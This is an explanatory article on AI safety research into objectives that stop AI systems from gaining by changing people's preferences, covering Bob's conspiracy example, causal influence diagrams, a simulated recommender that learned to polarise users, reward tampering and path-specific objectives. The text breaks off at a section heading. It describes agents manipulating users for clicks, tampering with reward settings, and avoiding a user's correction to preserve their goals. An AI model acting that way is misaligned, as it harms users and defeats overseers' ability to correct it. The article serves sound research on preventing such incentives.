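# Training objectives that remove an AI system's incentive to change human preferences

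## Why would an AI system have an incentive to change what people want?

Many AI systems learn from signs that people are satisfied. Recommenders on video and news sites learn from clicks, and developers train chatbots partly on how people rate the answers. Such a system can raise its score by finding out what people want and supplying it, or by changing people so that they want things that are easier to supply. Since the late 2010s, some AI safety researchers have worked on training objectives that remove the incentive to change people's preferences while still rewarding the system for satisfying them.

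Their proposals differ mainly in which preferences they use to evaluate outcomes. Some objectives score every outcome by a record of a person's preferences at one moment. Others discard any part of the score that comes from changes in those preferences. Still others use an estimate of the preferences the person would have had without the system. This work uses "preference" broadly. A person's *preference state*, written θ (theta), is whatever determines how she evaluates things at a given time, including beliefs and moods as well as tastes and values.

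### A recommender that earns clicks

Suppose developers train a program to pick the next post for a reader of a news site using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the program receives a state (here, a record of the reader's clicks so far), takes an action (showing a post) and collects a reward (1 for a click, 0 otherwise). The program's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the *horizon*, H. With a horizon of one, only a click on the next post counts, but with a horizon of thirty, a post that gets no click may still be worth showing if it makes clicks on the following twenty-nine more likely.

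A reader's chance of clicking on a post depends on her preferences, and the posts she reads can change those preferences. If a sequence of posts leads to more clicks, training reinforces it, whether the posts matched her existing interests better or changed them. The system can therefore have an incentive to change preferences even if nobody programmed it to manipulate readers and it has no concept of a preference, because preferences are part of the environment in which it earns its reward.

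The usual mathematical model of such problems, the Markov decision process, leaves out changes in what people want. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and a single reward function that scores every step. A single function can't represent a person who would score the same step differently next month.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to include a person whose preferences can change. Its *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of possible preference states to the ordinary states, and each θ in Θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The current state, the current preference state and the system's action together determine how likely each next state and each next preference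 state is, so the system can move a person from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state" and interpret $R_\theta$ as the reward function that the best available method for learning preferences would return for the person in that state.

In their central example, a single user, Bob, has two preference states, "natural" and "influenced". The system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state or keeps him there. Bob scores the actions as follows.

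| Bob's preference state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a believer, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to lapse. Carroll and colleagues call this *normative ambiguity*: no policy is best by both sets of scores, so somebody has to decide which Bob's scores count.

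One obvious choice is to let each step take its score from the Bob who lives through it. Adding up those scores gives the *real-time reward* objective:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action and $\theta_t$ is Bob's preference state, all at step t. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over a long horizon in effect pursue this objective, because the click at step t depends on the user's preferences at step t.

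Bob starts out natural. If the system leaves him alone for all H steps, it collects 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 at the first step, where natural Bob is still the judge, and gains 100 at each of the H−1 steps after that:

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and influencing him scores 0. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and over ten steps the scores are 800 and 100. The two scores are equal at H = 200/90, or about 2.2, so from three steps on, the highest-scoring policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Mixed plans score lower than the better of these two. For example, with three steps available, waiting for one step and then influencing Bob for two yields only 10 − 100 + 100 = 10.

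While an AI system is changing a person, it gives up reward it could have earned from him as he was, so the change increases total reward only if enough steps remain to make up the loss. In Bob's case the lost reward is fixed, at 100 plus the 10 forgone, while the gain grows with every further step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for DR-MDPs with two preference states, no randomness in the transitions and no way back once the person has changed. If the long-run average reward available after the change exceeds the best long-run average without it by any fixed margin, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all policies that maximise real-time reward cause the change. This holds whether or not the change is good for the person. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because doing nothing brings him back, but the arithmetic is the same.

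Carroll and colleagues answer readers who see no problem with converting Bob because he ends up content. If the numbers are right, converting him does more good than harm by his own lights, but they point out that this conclusion rests on two disputed assumptions. The first is that a person's good over time is the sum of momentary scores, which they grant because the alternatives they study also add up rewards. The second is that 100 points from influenced Bob measure the same thing as 100 points from natural Bob, and on this they stay neutral. One could let natural Bob's dislike grow with the horizon until it outweighed everything that could follow, but influenced Bob could then raise his figures too, and so on without end. Real-time reward remains one possible view of what is good for Bob, but it loses any claim to be neutral between his two selves, which is what makes it look like a harmless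 default.

Engineers could instead treat θ as part of the state and go back to the ordinary model with its single reward function. But that function has to score each step for every value of θ, and the most natural way to do that is to use the scores of the current θ. This is real-time reward again, except that the choice is now implicit.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

The table of Bob's scores shows that, for one set of numbers, an AI system can gain from changing someone. Designers rarely have such numbers, but they usually know what affects what in their system because they built much of it, and they can infer a good deal from that alone.

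A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first variable directly affects the second. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Whether the lecture is online (L) affects attendance (A), which affects test results (T). It also affects test results directly, perhaps because students can replay the hard parts. The graph has the arrows L → A, A → T and L → T, and no loops.

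A *structural causal model* adds a function to each node of the graph so that the values can be calculated. The function computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and a separate random term, which represents whatever the model leaves out. The values of the random terms determine the value of every variable.

With such a model, we can distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it. Suppose the lecturer tends to go online in weeks when flu is going round. The records will show low attendance whenever the lecture was online, but part of that is due to the flu. Finding the effect of going online itself requires a different calculation, for which we use the *do-operator*. To compute the effect of do(L = online), we delete the function that normally determines L, set L to "online" and recompute everything downstream. This removes the arrow from flu to L but keeps the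 arrow from flu to attendance. $A_l$ denotes the attendance that results when an intervention sets L to l.

We can also nest these hypotheticals. In $T_{A_l}$, attendance takes the value it would have had if the lecture were online, but the lecture stays in the room. This isolates the part of the effect on test results that comes through attendance. Analysts of recommenders need the same method, with a person's opinions in place of attendance.

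A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with two extra kinds of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, represent an agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds, represent what the agent's training maximises, and no arrows leave them. All other variables are circles. An arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it decides. Adding a function for every node except the decision turns the diagram into a *structural causal influence model*. The missing function is the policy. Once training or an analyst supplies it, the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and the do-operator applies as before.

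### The instrumental control incentive

With this apparatus Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave a formal definition of what it means for an agent to gain through its own effect on a variable. Let D be the decision, X the variable of interest, and $\mathcal{U}$ the total utility. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X, in a given decision context, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

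$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

The symbol $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides. The right-hand side is the utility it expects from acting optimally. On the left, the agent still acts optimally, but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while every other consequence of the real decision stays the same. If this substitution changes expected utility, part of the agent's score depends on its effect on X. Carey and colleagues had specified that, for what they called a control incentive, every optimal policy must have some context with non-zero probability, and some alternative decision d, for which the two sides differ.

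An example with invented numbers illustrates the formula. A site can show a user either political or apolitical posts. The posts affect her opinions, and the posts and her opinions together affect how often she clicks. Political posts stir her up, and she clicks on 60 per cent of them. Apolitical posts leave her calm, and she clicks on 40 per cent of them, so the site does best by showing political posts. Now suppose the site showed her political posts but she had the calm opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, and that she then clicked on only 30 per cent. Clicks would fall by half, so there is an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. If a calm user also clicked on 60 per cent of political posts, her opinions would make no difference to the click rate. The site would still show political posts and her opinions would still shift, but the shift would no longer increase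 clicks, so there would be no instrumental control incentive.

Both versions have the same diagram, with arrows from posts to opinions, from opinions to clicks and from posts to clicks. This is why Everitt and colleagues distinguish between a model, which has all its functions filled in, and its graph. A model either has an incentive or lacks one, while a graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model that fits the graph has it. They prove that a graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forward) from the decision through X to a utility node.

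The proof is short for graphs with no directed path from the decision through X to utility. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, and the swap replaces X with itself. If no directed path leads from X to utility, then utility is the same whatever value X takes. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal for any functions. For any graph that does contain the path, Everitt and colleagues show how to construct functions for which the two sides differ. A designer can therefore rule out the incentive without knowing the functions if the path is missing and the graph is right. If the path is present, whether the incentive exists depends on the functions.

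Because the path must start at the decision, the definition excludes things that would be useful to an agent but that it cannot influence. An earlier definition by Everitt and co-authors lacked this requirement. Carey and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a chess program that would win at once if its opponent resigned. Under the earlier definition, the program has an incentive concerning its opponent's resignation even when no move could cause it.

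The inequality sign in the definition requires only that the two values differ, so the definition is broader than the everyday meaning of "incentive to change". Bob's case shows this if the system's whole plan is treated as a single decision. With a horizon of three, the best plan is to influence him throughout, for 100 points. If his preference states are replaced with those he would have had if left alone, natural Bob judges all three showings, for −300. The two values differ, so the incentive exists. With a horizon of two, the best plan is to do nothing, for 20 points. If his preference state is replaced with the one that influence would have produced, influenced Bob gives the second step −100, for a total of −90. The values differ again, so the incentive exists over two steps as well, but there it favours keeping Bob as he is.

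Carroll and colleagues' definition is closer to ordinary speech in this respect. They say an objective creates an incentive to influence when every optimal policy makes the person's reward functions evolve differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. By this definition, Bob's system has no such incentive over two steps but has one over three. The definition is also broader in one way, because it includes changes that are side effects and earn the system no reward.

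### Two recommenders that differ in what earns reward

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to two versions of a recommender. In both, the user has some original opinions, and the system can consult the designers' model of those opinions when it decides which posts to show. The posts then influence the user's opinions, and the diagram has a separate node for the resulting opinions.

In one version the utility is the user's actual clicks. Clicks depend on the posts and on her opinions at the time, so the diagram contains the path

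posts → influenced opinions → clicks

and the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. As an illustration of how the numbers might make the incentive real, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on, in which case posts that provoke strong emotion raise the click rate later. The graph admits no such incentive on the user's *original* opinions. They affect clicks, and a recommender that could choose them would profit, but no arrow leads to them from the decision.

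The other version has the same user, the same posts and the same effect of posts on opinions. The designers change only the reward, which is now the number of clicks that a separate model, trained on the user's original opinions, predicts for the chosen posts. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the utility node. By the criterion, the policy therefore has no incentive to change them, whatever numbers are assigned to the diagram. The posts still affect predicted clicks, so the policy favours posts the user would have liked given her original opinions. The obvious weakness is that it keeps doing so even after she changes her mind for her own reasons.

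Whether the path is gone depends on how the designers build the prediction model. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the user would click on if earlier posts had not influenced her. They propose training it on how many clicks each post would receive if the site offered that post by itself. If engineers instead fit the model to clicks from users who have already spent weeks with the recommender, and keep refitting it as new clicks come in, the path reopens even though the reward formula is the same. Posts influence users' opinions, those opinions affect the recorded clicks, and the clicks change the model and therefore its predictions.

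Everitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. It does not measure how strong an incentive is, so it cannot rank two designs whose diagrams both contain a path. It assumes that the causal structure is known. They argue that this is less of a problem than usual for artificial agents, since many of the arrows follow from how designers set up the agent and its objective. The diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

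The theorem covers one decision, whereas a recommender makes thousands. To apply it anyway, one can treat the initial choice of a policy as the single decision, as with the system's plan in the calculation for Bob. One can also fix the policies for all later decisions and examine only the present one, an approach that Everitt and colleagues take from earlier work on influence diagrams. Carroll and colleagues note that Everitt and others discussed in 2023 how to extend the definition itself to several decisions.

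### A simulated recommender that learned to polarise its users

A path in a diagram does not show whether a learning algorithm would find and use it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning might learn to make choices for their long-run effect on the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a version of this concern in a small simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021; final version published in 2023).

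They begin with a diagram of a recommender that works over many steps. The system's state is its record of the user's recent clicks, and its reward comes from new clicks. They then point out that this record omits the user's preferences. For example, two students may have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends were in the photographs. The system's state is the same for both, but she is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden node for the user's preferences at each step, with an arrow from it to the next state. Because reading can change interests, it also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the next preference node. Together, these arrows make a path from a recommendation, through later preferences and clicks, to later reward.

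In Kasirzadeh and Evans's terms, *user tampering* is *learnable* if a recommender could raise its expected reward by influencing users' hidden preferences. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. They distinguish this from the better-known problem of an agent that corrupts its own reward function. In user tampering, the user's preferences change while the reward function stays the same, so a click is worth as much at the end as at the start.

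The simulation has three sources of political posts: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. Each of its five simulated users has a fixed probability of clicking on a post from each source. The "strong left" user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. The "moderate left" user's probabilities are 0.3 for left-wing posts, 0.25 for centrist posts and 0.1 for right-wing posts. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user clicks on centrist posts with probability 0.4 and on posts from either side with probability 0.2. Each episode consists of thirty recommendations to one randomly chosen user.

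One further rule lets the recommender change what users want. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user receives a post from the opposing side, his chance of clicking on posts from his own side rises, to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from field research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They describe their rule as a great simplification of that finding.

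If a recommender had identified the strong-left user and showed him only left-wing posts, it would expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose instead that it first needed as many as sixteen right-wing posts to drive him to the maximum. Those posts would bring in 1.6 clicks and the remaining fourteen, all left-wing, would bring in 10.5, for a total of 12.1. The detour therefore earns about as many clicks even when it takes up more than half of the episode, and it earns many more if the user shifts faster.

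Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. They chose the non-neural form because it provably converges on the best policy. A neural version might have settled on a harmless policy only because it failed to find a better one. After training, they ran the recommender for 10,000 episodes with each user.

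The recommender treated left-wing users in three phases. During roughly the first quarter of an episode it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts and learned from the responses what type of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often than they had at the start. Right-wing users got the same pattern with the sides reversed. The polarising rule did not affect the centrist user, whose recommendations followed his initial preferences. This contrast is the best evidence that the second phase was there for its effect on the user, since a recommender that was only exploring would have had no reason to skip that phase for the centrist. The same phases appeared with four users who had not been part of the training, including an "extremely left"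 and an "extremely right" one.

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulated users, so their experiment doesn't show whether real readers respond this way. It does clearly show that an ordinary algorithm can learn to exploit such an effect without being instructed to polarise. The algorithm found a plan that gives up reward for a quarter of the episode in order to gain more later. The simulation was tiny compared with a commercial platform, with five users, three sources and thirty steps, and Kasirzadeh and Evans called for tests with neural networks, longer episodes and more detailed simulated users.

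Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained recommender with a much cruder one, and the result is harder to interpret. The crude recommender picked posts at random for the first third of an episode, then stayed with whichever source had done best so far. It earned about as much reward as the trained one. They see this as a reason for more concern, because training repeatedly converged on a polarising policy even though one that didn't deliberately polarise was available at nearly the same reward. But the similar rewards suggest that the gain from tampering was modest in this environment. The crude recommender is an imperfect benchmark for harmlessness, because about a third of its ten random picks would come from the opposing side, and each of those polarises the user a little too.

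## What happens when a system is judged by the preferences people started with?

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues removed a recommender's incentive to change its users' opinions by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the users' original opinions. That model is an example of *frozen preferences*, a record or model of what a person wanted at one moment, which designers use to judge everything that happens afterwards. Other researchers have applied the same idea to whole reward functions. Freezing preferences removes one incentive to change people, but a system can still change a person a great deal while pursuing what they used to want.

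### A frozen model of clicks

On the causal diagram, the switch from real clicks to predicted ones removes the arrow

influenced opinions → reward

In the invented example of political and apolitical posts, the site rewarded for real clicks did best by stirring its user up. Suppose the site is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted from her calm opinions. The predicted click rate is 30 per cent for political posts and 40 per cent for apolitical ones, so the site shows her apolitical posts and she stays calm. Its click rate is then 40 per cent instead of 60, which means its owners give up a third of the clicks.

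If she would click on 60 per cent of political posts even while calm, the frozen model ranks political posts highly too, and her opinions shift exactly as they would have on the other site. Carey and colleagues warn that having no incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because pursuing the proxy can lead to the same decisions. Here the site has no incentive to change her opinions, but the posts with the most predicted clicks also change them.

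Keeping the effects of earlier posts out of the model prevents some harmless planning along with the harmful kind. For example, a model that treats each post separately can't learn that the second half of a story does better after the first half.

### Agents that keep their current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents whose reward function can change while they operate. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so developers often train them on human feedback. An agent may then be able to influence its reward by influencing that feedback.

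The running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine its reward for each rock and each diamond. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. If the agent walks onto the user's square, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip a setting itself by walking onto it. An agent that maximises ordinary reward sets both to +1 and then pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

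The remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for programs that can rewrite all of their own code. An ordinary agent scores each future state with whatever reward function will be in force by then. Schmidhuber's agent scores every future state with the reward function it has now. If $R_k$ is the reward function at the current step k, $s_t$ is the state at step t and m is the last step, the agent maximises

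$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R_k(s_t) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R_t(s_t)$$

Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors call this *current-reward-function optimisation*. On the causal diagram, it removes the arrow from each later reward function to the reward for the same step. The agent in the grid no longer gains by setting the reward for diamonds to +1, because its current reward function, which rewards rocks, determines every reward.

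The agent will still act on the new reward function after the change, so its later actions can conflict with its earlier ones. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, several more clearing them out to make room for diamonds. This is called *time inconsistency*. Whether an agent has a reason to protect its current reward function depends on whether it takes time inconsistency into account when it plans.

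A *TI-considering* agent does allow for it. It predicts that a corrected version of itself will stop gathering rocks, which is bad by the standard it uses now. The diagram for this agent still has a path through the reward function:

present action → next reward function → next action → later state → reward by the present function

The agent can use this path to keep its next reward function the same as its present one. In the grid, it walks around the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. This is a small example of Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents will tend to preserve their goals so that their future actions serve those goals.

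A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present reward function will determine all its later actions. In the diagram of what this agent optimises, no arrow runs from the next reward function to the next action. This breaks the path above, so the agent gains nothing by preserving or changing its reward function. In the grid, the shortest way to the rocks crosses the user's square. The agent takes that route, the user corrects the settings, and the agent gathers diamonds as the user intended. It did not resist correction because its plan relied on a false prediction of its own behaviour. Everitt and colleagues take the idea from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work (2016) on agents that people can safely interrupt.

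Which agent is better depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The TI-ignoring agent is simpler to program because it only needs to predict future states. The TI-considering agent must also predict future reward functions and work backwards from the last step to find what each later version of itself would do.

Q-learning, a common algorithm, values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it, and earlier analyses suggest that this makes it TI-ignoring. Some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that uses the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering. But ignoring time inconsistency does not remove the incentive to change preferences unless the system is also scored by the preferences people started with. Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarising recommender used Q-learning, and it could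 still gain by changing its users because their current preferences determined every click.

These results depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. For both kinds of agent, the reward function must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world, not which reward function is in force later. For the TI-considering agent, the reward functions must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Under these assumptions, a TI-considering agent's only incentive to influence its reward function is to preserve it, and a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it.

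Everitt and colleagues describe how the assumptions can fail. If others can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A TI-considering agent might also tamper to see the user's reaction, if that reaction would reveal something useful. Privacy is a reasonable assumption for a program that nobody else reads, but a poor one for a person's preferences, because people act on what they want and so change the world themselves.

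### The initial-reward objective

Carroll and colleagues study a version of freezing in which the scorer is the person at the start. Their *initial-reward* objective is

$$U_{IR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $\theta_0$ is the person's preference state at step 0. The formula differs from real-time reward only in its subscript, which stays at 0 while the person changes. On the diagram, this removes every arrow from a later preference state directly to the reward. Carroll and colleagues see the objective as one reading of a common recipe for training AI systems, in which developers learn a model of what someone wants and then train a system to score well on that model.

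Judging the system by initial preferences works well for Bob, the man whom a real-time system turns into a conspiracy theorist, as long as he starts out natural. Natural Bob always scores being left alone highest, so the system leaves him alone at every step, however long the horizon.

The objective is also easier to build than the alternatives. It needs only a model of a person's initial preferences and doesn't require a forecast of how those preferences would develop with or without the system. Designers don't have to decide which changes in a person are good.

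Everitt and colleagues also argue that engineers can try to isolate or encrypt whatever produces the reward, but a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. An agent that gains nothing by interfering with the reward has no reason to look for a way around them. They analysed optimal agents and named experimental tests of practical algorithms as an important next step.

Freezing the preferences used to judge a system doesn't always remove its reason to influence people, even though its objective ignores any changes in their preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with small examples. They agree that the initial-reward objective removes what they call direct incentives for influence, but in each example, a system that scores well by the person's starting preferences also changes the person or keeps him from changing.

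### Reward lock-in

Suppose Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the developers record his preferences. In this influenced state, he scores the posts at 100 and being left alone at −100. The system therefore shows him conspiracy theories at every step, which scores 1,000 over ten steps, compared with −1,000 for doing nothing. If it had done nothing, he would have returned to his natural state after one step.

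In a variant of this example, Bob has a small chance of recovering by himself despite the posts. Natural Bob doesn't want to see more of them, and by his current preferences the next one would score −100. By the frozen record it still scores 100, so the system shows it and Bob is influenced again at the following step. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, meaning that the system keeps a person at the preferences its objective was built on, or returns him to them.

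If Bob starts out influenced, a real-time reward system would also keep showing him the posts, because he enjoys them. The two objectives differ after he recovers. The real-time system then leaves him alone, which earns 10 points instead of −100 with one step left, and 20 instead of 0 with two steps left. The initial-reward system goes back to showing him conspiracy theories even on the last step, when converting him can't increase the reward at any later step.

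Lock-in occurs in this example because the action that the old record rewards also happens to influence Bob. The system gets 100 points for showing the post whether or not he believes it, so it gains nothing from his beliefs. By the criterion in *Agent Incentives*, it therefore has no instrumental control incentive on his later preferences. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that also counts side effects, and under it the system does have an incentive to influence him.

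A therapy chatbot is a less artificial case. Carroll and colleagues imagine that developers learn a reward model from the current preferences of a user called Charlie, then train the chatbot in long simulated conversations to score well on it. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. He is seeking therapy in order to change, but the objective doesn't reward the chatbot for helping him change unless he already values that change.

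Some people want to be held to their earlier preferences. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. An assistant judged by her initial preferences would refuse, as she had asked. But it would also refuse if she had changed her mind after careful thought. The initial-reward formula has no term that distinguishes a lapse from a considered change of mind, and Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the assistant should follow Alice's earlier or later preferences.

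### The Writer's Curse

In Bob's case, the system keeps him at his starting preferences, but such a system can also drive a person away from the starting preferences it uses to score every step. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example they call the Writer's Curse, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would then come to hate life as a poet. Judged by his starting preferences, the best policy is still to get him writing and keep encouraging him indefinitely. The assistant follows that policy, and Derek's preferences change so that every further step of his life as a poet scores −10. After a hundred such steps, his total is −1,000 by his new preferences, but the objective counts all hundred as successes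 because it still uses his starting ones.

The assistant doesn't need Derek to hate poetry. The hatred comes with the life he wanted, and the objective ignores it. Carroll and colleagues point out that sometimes the link is tighter, and the outcomes that score best by the starting preferences are out of reach unless the preferences change. Take a man who wants to be fit but dislikes running. If a system scores his future by his present wish to be fit, the most effective plan may be to make him love running. The diagram then contains the path

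system's action → later preferences → his own behaviour → fitness → reward by his starting preferences

This is an instrumental incentive to change what he likes, and freezing the reward function does not remove it. The path exists because human preferences violate the privacy assumption. The man acts on his new love of running, and his running changes the state that the objective scores. Most people would welcome this change, but the same path would exist if the system had made him ashamed of his body instead.

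The recommender with a frozen click model avoids this problem because its reward depends only on which posts it shows and on the old model's predictions, not on what the user does later. The drawback is that designers can't reward the system for results in the user's life, so it can't learn to get someone fit, for example.

### How bad the later self's life can get

The initial-reward objective doesn't limit how unhappy the later Derek can become. If his score were −10,000 instead of −10, the best policy would stay the same, because the objective uses only the starting Derek's scores. But Derek's real-time total would fall a thousand times as fast. Since the later score could be any number, Carroll and colleagues conclude that a policy that is optimal by initial reward can be arbitrarily bad by real-time reward.

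Bob's conversion showed that real-time reward is a questionable standard, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge its limitations. They still think it counts against an objective if the system keeps someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer holds. A defender of freezing could reply that Derek knew poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, so the system is respecting his informed choice. This reply depends on how well he understood the choice. Someone who expects a modest amount of unhappiness hasn't agreed to an unlimited amount, but the objective treats the two kinds of agreement alike.

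### Why periodic retraining may not help

An obvious fix is to update the record of people's preferences every month or so. This could work for Derek, because if the developers ask him again after he has become a poet, he tells them he hates it, and the updated model gives the assistant a reason to help him stop. But the update wouldn't give him back the months he has already spent writing, and it helps only if he can still quit.

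Bob's case is harder. Suppose the developers retrain the model after the system has kept him influenced for a month. They ask him what he wants, and he sincerely says conspiracy theories. As Carroll and colleagues observe, a locked-in person may restate the preference that keeps him there. The developers then record the same preference as before, and the system shows him the same posts for another month. An update helps only if Bob happens to be in his natural state when the developers ask, and the system's posts make that unlikely.

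Retraining can also bring back an incentive that freezing had removed. Suppose a system plans beyond the next update and allows for its effects, like the TI-considering agent in the grid. After the update, the system will act on a new model based on Bob's preferences that day, but it judges those later actions by its current model. It therefore gains by keeping Bob's preferences as they are until the developers have asked him. Designers can avoid this by making the system ignore future updates when it plans. This would not help Bob if he has already been influenced, since the posts that score highest on the current model are the same ones that keep him influenced.

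## How does a path-specific objective ignore gains that come from changed preferences?

A system judged by frozen preferences keeps serving what people wanted when its developers recorded those preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed an objective that lets a system adapt as people's preferences change but gives it no credit for gains that come from changing them. The objective relies on a method for splitting an effect into the parts that arise through different causal paths.

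### Direct and indirect effects

The method comes from Judea Pearl, whose paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's *total effect* is the difference in patients' outcomes between giving it and withholding it, including any effects of the aspirin. A manufacturer considering removing the headaches needs to know instead how well the drug would work if it no longer changed anyone's aspirin intake.

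Pearl's answer is the *natural direct effect*, which is the effect of giving the drug while keeping each patient's aspirin at the level he would have taken without it. Giving everyone a set dose of aspirin can produce a different result. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. His natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug he takes no aspirin. But if doctors gave him aspirin whether or not he was on the drug, the drug would help him. The *natural indirect effect* is the effect of withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin he would have taken with it.

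The invented site with political and apolitical posts works the same way, with the reader's opinions in place of the aspirin. I'll also assume that her click rate on apolitical posts is 35 per cent when she is stirred up.

| Posts shown | Reader calm | Reader stirred up |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 40% | 35% |
| Political | 30% | 60% |

Apolitical posts leave her calm and political posts stir her up. The total effect of switching to political posts is 60 − 40 = 20 points. The natural direct effect, which keeps her opinions as apolitical posts would have left them, is 30 − 40 = −10 points. The natural indirect effect, which keeps the posts apolitical but changes her opinions as political posts would have, is 35 − 40 = −5 points.

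The direct and indirect effects are both negative although the total is positive. Stirring her up adds points only in combination with political posts, and neither calculation includes that combination. Pearl shows that the two effects add up to the total in linear systems but not in general. To remove the gains that come from changed opinions, the designers therefore have to calculate the direct effect itself. Subtracting the indirect effect from the total would give 20 − (−5) = 25 points, which favours political posts even more strongly than the total does.

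Pearl then extends the idea to any set of paths. Suppose a treatment X affects Z, that X and Z affect W, and that Z and W affect the outcome Y. We want only the effect that travels along X → Z → W → Y. Holding Z or W constant would destroy it, since both must change along the way. Instead, we alter what each function receives. Inputs that arrive along a chosen arrow take their values under the new treatment x, and all other inputs take the values they would have had under the default treatment x\*. Leaving out the random terms, this gives

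$$z = f_Z(x), \qquad w = f_W(z, x^*), \qquad y = f_Y(z^*, w)$$

where z\* is the value of Z under x\*. The *path-specific effect* is this y minus the outcome under the default. In this calculation Z has one value when it feeds into W and another when it feeds into Y. No real patient can be in that position, which is why such effects are hard to measure.

### Robust state and delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into two parts. The *delicate state*, Z, is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Everything else is the *robust state*, S. In a recommender system, a user's preferences might be delicate, while the bandwidth her videos use is robust, because the company knows what it costs.

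A state can be hard to reward for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank its possible values, as with political opinions, or designers may not trust themselves to write the ranking down. The law may forbid the reward, as it might for a trading program that deliberately moves a market price. Even a correct reward may be impossible to enforce if the delicate state is the reward function itself, because a modified version might no longer penalize the agent for having modified it.

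Leaving Z out of the reward isn't enough, because Z can still affect the reward through S, as it did with the man who wanted to be fit but disliked running.

### Cutting the arrows into the delicate state

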